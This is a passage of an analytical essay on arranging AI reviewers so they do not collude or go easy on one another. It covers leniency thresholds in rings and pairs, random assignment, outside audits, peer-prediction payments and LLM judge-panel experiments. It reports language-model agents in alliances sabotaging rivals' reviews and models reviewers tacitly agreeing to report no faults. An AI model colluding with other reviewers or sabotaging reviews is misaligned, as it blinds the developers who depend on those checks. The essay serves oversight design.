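Retaliation also requires memory. An agent that starts each review with no record of earlier ones can't know who reported it. It also has no chance to retaliate if it never sees the same partner again. Agents are more like sellers if they keep notes, work from a shared list of faults, or stay on the same project for months.

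The instructions also differ. The language-model sellers were told to maximise profit, which gave them a reason to keep prices high. A reviewer told to find faults has a reason to report them even if it earns nothing by doing so. Payoffs alone may not predict how far it follows that instruction when its own work is also under review. *When Reviews Gate Access* reports simulations in which language-model agents engaged in in-group sabotage that a payoff-based model did not predict.

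Developers also have more control over AI reviewers than competition authorities have over rival firms. They can choose what each reviewer is rewarded for, which records it keeps and whose work it sees.

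## Ways to arrange a small group of reviewers

A developer that can't afford more reviewers can still change who reviews whom. In fixed pairs, two agents review each other, and the model of mutual leniency gives a threshold of b/l, where b is what an agent gains by reporting and l is what it loses by being reported. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 0.25. In a ring, agent 1 reviews agent 2, agent 2 reviews agent 3, and so on until the last agent reviews agent 1. A reported agent can't retaliate directly, because it doesn't review the agent that reported it.

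Suppose agent 1 starts reporting in a ring of five where each agent sees only the reports against itself. Agent 2 notices and starts reporting agent 3 in the second round. Agent 3 follows in the third round, agent 4 in the fourth and agent 5 in the fifth, when agent 1 is reported for the first time. With n agents, agent 1 earns b in every round and loses l from round n onwards. Leniency therefore lasts if

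b ≤ l × δⁿ⁻¹,

which gives δ ≥ (b/l)^(1/(n−1)). With l = 4b, the threshold is 0.50 for three agents, 0.63 for four and 0.71 for five.

This assumes that every agent commits one reportable fault per round and that an agent, once reported, reports everything it finds from then on. Agent 2 has no reason to hold back, because agent 1 will keep reporting it anyway. The secrecy matters more than the ring, because if all the agents can read a shared log, they can all start reporting in the second round, and the threshold falls back to 0.25.

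Patient agents can still be lenient in a ring. If the discount factor is the chance that the project continues for another round, 0.71 corresponds to an expected 3.4 rounds. A ring of five prevents leniency only on projects expected to last fewer rounds than that.

People arranged in a ring can also keep passing favours along. *Indirect reciprocity in cyclical networks* (Levati, 2005) describes an experiment with groups of three and six in which each person could help only the next, and whatever they passed on was tripled. Mutual cooperation arose, although group size and strategic motives also mattered.

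A ring needs no more reviews than fixed pairs, but the developer can't always assign work to the agent that knows most about it. Keeping reports private also stops the agents from learning from faults found elsewhere.

### Rotation and random assignment

A developer could instead draw new reviewers at random every round. If reports stay private and each agent still has one reviewer, the threshold for five agents is about 0.49, between the thresholds for fixed pairs and a ring. Once one agent breaks the silence, reporting spreads faster than in a ring because a reported agent may review any other agent next, including the one that reported it.

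Random assignment protects better against a few allies inside a larger honest group. *When Reviews Gate Access* shows that the chance of a piece of work getting at least one allied reviewer is at most R × m/(A − 1), where R is the number of reviewers per piece, m the number of the author's allies and A the size of the pool. For an alliance of 20 in a pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, this limit is 0.8 per cent. For an alliance of two in a group of five, with two reviewers per piece, it is 50 per cent, so random assignment gives small groups little protection. If reviewers can bid for papers and one bid in ten succeeds, a paper from the alliance of 20 gets at least one allied reviewer 87 per cent of the time, even in the pool of 10,000.

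Random assignment also makes it harder for allies to check on each other. In the model in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, a reviewer whose ally never turns up can't tell whether the ally stopped asking for the paper or asked and was unlucky, much like Green and Porter's firms. Suppose the allies have a discount factor of 0.9 and need at least 0.5 to cooperate. To deter cheating, they must end the deal after at most six rounds without a favour. If requests succeed half the time, an honest ally has only a 3 per cent chance of five failures in a row, so a five-round limit works. If only one request in four succeeds, bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes eleven rounds, which is too long to deter cheating.

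Telling language models that they belong to an alliance can by itself change how they review. *When Reviews Gate Access* simulated conferences of 50 language-model agents, ten of them in two alliances of five. DeepSeek agents in an alliance marked down rivals' papers in 75 per cent of the cases where they could, compared with 12 per cent for other reviewers. Some of that served the alliance's goal, but members still did it 39 per cent of the time when told to count only their own papers. Under the same rules, Qwen agents in an alliance did it 30 per cent of the time with the joint goal and 26 per cent without it, compared with 13 to 15 per cent for outsiders. The result is a reason not to describe reviewers as a team, but it isn't evidence of tacit leniency, because these alliances were explicit.

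The best field evidence on assigning reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of these audits. Plants had been choosing and paying their own auditors. Rotation was compulsory, and an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, but 29 per cent of audits in the comparison group still falsely reported readings below the legal limit.

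The experiment covered 473 plants and changed four things for about half of them:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, compared with about 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

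False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points, and the plants' pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show the effect of random assignment alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the remeasurement. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy also helped.

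The fee was nearly twice the usual one, although the usual fee often didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements. In academic reviewing, the main loss is expertise. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* cites a measured fall of 5 to 15 per cent in how well papers match their reviewers when assignment is randomised to limit collusion.

### Outside checks and divided supervision

The technicians in Gujarat were an outside check on the auditors. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) analyses a similar choice in theory. A firm's owners can check on a manager through an internal auditor, who is free but may collude with the manager, or pay for an external auditor who won't. Punishing the manager more harshly can backfire, because the manager is then willing to offer the internal auditor a larger bribe.

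The leniency model shows how often an outside reviewer would have to step in. Suppose it re-examines a share x of the work and always finds the fault. The author then loses l as usual, and the reviewer that kept silent pays a fine F. Under leniency, each agent loses x(l + F) per round on average. If everyone reports everything, each loses l − b. No amount of patience can sustain leniency once

x ≥ (l − b)/(l + F).

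If the penalty for faults is l = 4b and there is no fine for silence, the outside reviewer has to check 75 per cent of the work. A fine of 11b lowers this to 20 per cent, the same share as in Gujarat. If the developer then raises the penalty for faults to 10b without changing the fine, the required share rises to 43 per cent. Kofman and Lawarree describe the same kind of backfiring. The developer therefore does better to penalise silence than to increase the penalty for faults.

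The fine also applies to honest mistakes. A reviewer that misses 30 per cent of faults would pay 0.66b per round on average and earn only 0.7b from its reports, so it would have a strong reason to report anything doubtful. An outside reviewer with the same blind spots as the group would also miss some of the faults. If the outside reviewer is a person, checking a fifth of the work may cost more than all the AI reviews combined and delay the work being checked.

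Developers could also divide supervision among several reviewers, all of whom may be corruptible. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting regulatory tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can make collusion cheaper to prevent. The result holds only if each regulator's corrupt offer is one the firm would accept whatever its circumstances.

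Suppose hiding two secrets is worth 10 to a firm, and hiding only one is worth 4. A single regulator that knows both can demand up to 10 for its silence, so the government must pay it at least 10 to reveal them. If two regulators each know one secret, neither can tell what the other will do, so neither can demand more than 4 and be sure the firm will accept. The government can then keep both honest by paying each of them 4, or 8 in total.

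This argument concerns bribes, and tacitly lenient reviewers don't pay each other. It supports giving each reviewer only part of the information if agents might make deals, but has little bearing on leniency sustained by retaliation. Divided supervision can also miss faults that show up only when someone puts the parts together.

### Paying reviewers for matching reports

If nobody knows the right answer, a developer might reward a reviewer when its report matches another's. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, give the example of a plumber who does good work 75 per cent of the time. A client is paid only if their report matches another client's, and receives $1.54 if both report good work or $2.62 if both report bad work.

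A client earns more by reporting honestly if the other client is honest too. A satisfied client thinks the other has an 87 per cent chance of being satisfied, so a good report earns $1.34 on average and a bad one $0.34. A dissatisfied client thinks the other has a 39 per cent chance of being satisfied, so a bad report earns $1.60 on average and a good one $0.60. Across both cases, honest clients earn about $1.40 on average.

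But if everyone always files a bad report, each earns $2.62 while ignoring the plumber. If everyone always files a good report, each earns $1.54, which is also more than honesty earns. AI reviewers paid this way could likewise all answer "no fault found" every time, without needing the threat of retaliation to keep them doing so.

Comparing more reports can remove the equilibria in which reports carry no information. In Jurca and Faltings's example with four clients, a client earns $12.37 for a bad report if exactly one of the other three reports is good, and $6.29 for a good report if exactly two of the others are. When all four say the same thing, they earn nothing, and a client that alone reports differently earns a small sum. Honest reporting is then the only equilibrium in which every client follows the same fixed rule. This result is useful for copies of one model that can't communicate,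 because they may well follow the same rule.

If the clients can agree to follow different rules from one another, such as two always answering "good" and two always answering "bad", no number of reports makes honesty the only equilibrium. No payment scheme can make honesty strictly better for each of them if they compare experiences before reporting.

If only some of the reviewers collude and the rest are honest, a payment scheme can make honesty the colluders' best choice, as long as they are no more than half the group. A group therefore needs at least four reviewers to withstand two colluders. Six would be more practical, because across 5,000 randomly generated examples the payments rose steeply once the scheme had to withstand collusion by more than a third of the group.

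All these reviewers have to check the same work, and the developer has to know in advance how often faults occur and how reliably reviewers detect them. The payments also reward agreement, so reviewers who share a blind spot would be paid for missing the same fault.

### Separate, mixed and divided AI reviews

Recent experiments have varied what AI reviewers see, how many there are and how they split the work. These reviewers earned nothing for reports and could not retaliate, so the results are about accuracy, not whether reviewers go easy on each other.

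Collecting verdicts before reviewers see one another's opinions can prevent large errors. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models from five families judge whether content was unsafe, first alone and then after seeing a message about six invented peers. The majority wrongly flagged 21.6 per cent of the harmless items when the models judged alone, 43 per cent when the peers declined to comment, and 100 per cent when the peers all called the item unsafe.

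The models switched to "unsafe" 75 per cent of the time when peers pushed them that way, but to "safe" only 17 per cent of the time when pushed the other way. Sharing opinions therefore led to false alarms more than to missed faults, at least among these fairly small models. Having reviewers judge separately avoids this, but they will report some faults twice and can't build on each other's findings.

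Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. In *RoPoLL* (2026), which used a pool of 13 AI judges, the gains levelled off at about three judges. Hossain and colleagues found that varying the prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

A panel may not beat its best member. On one set of questions, Kohli's nine judges together scored 72.0 per cent, and the best judge alone scored 71.8. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's score and the score independent judges would have achieved. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel of 21 combinations beat every individual judge. Running one good reviewer is cheaper than running a panel, but the developer needs test items with known answers to identify it, and the best judge on one of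 Kohli's sets was not the best on another.

*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether dividing the work helps. In the first arrangement, one AI reviewer checked 300 synthetic credit memos against six requirements. In the second, three copies of the same model checked the same memos, with two requirements each. In the third, the single reviewer did the whole job three times, and a fault counted if any review flagged it. Each cell shows the share of faults caught, followed by the share of faultless items wrongly flagged.

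| Model | One review | Team of three, work divided | Three full reviews, any flag counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% / 16.0% | 73% / 25.4% | 85% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79% / 4.7% | 83% / 7.6% | 96% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83% / 1.3% | 88% / 2.5% | 93% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% / 0.0% | 99% / 1.3% | 100% / 0.1% |

For three of the four models, the divided team caught more faults than a single review but also raised more false alarms. With Haiku, three full reviews caught more faults than the divided team and had nearly the same rate of false alarms. The Qwen comparison is less controlled because the repeated reviews used a more random setting.

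Many of the Sonnet team's false alarms arose because a reviewer hadn't been told what the others were checking. For example, one agent kept flagging a sentence about a housing allowance that fell under another agent's requirement. When Liu showed each agent the other four requirements, Sonnet's false alarms fell from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent and Haiku's from 2.5 to 1.3 per cent. The Qwen models showed no clear improvement. Developers who divide the work should therefore tell each reviewer what the others cover, although this would also make it easier for reviewers to leave work to one another.

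The divided team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one review, and three full reviews used about three times as many. False alarms also matter more when faults are rare. In Liu's memos, 37 per cent of the items checked contained a fault. If only 2 per cent did and the error rates stayed the same, a missed fault would have to be as harmful as 11 false alarms with Haiku, or 38 with the smaller Qwen model, for the divided team to be worth using over a single review.
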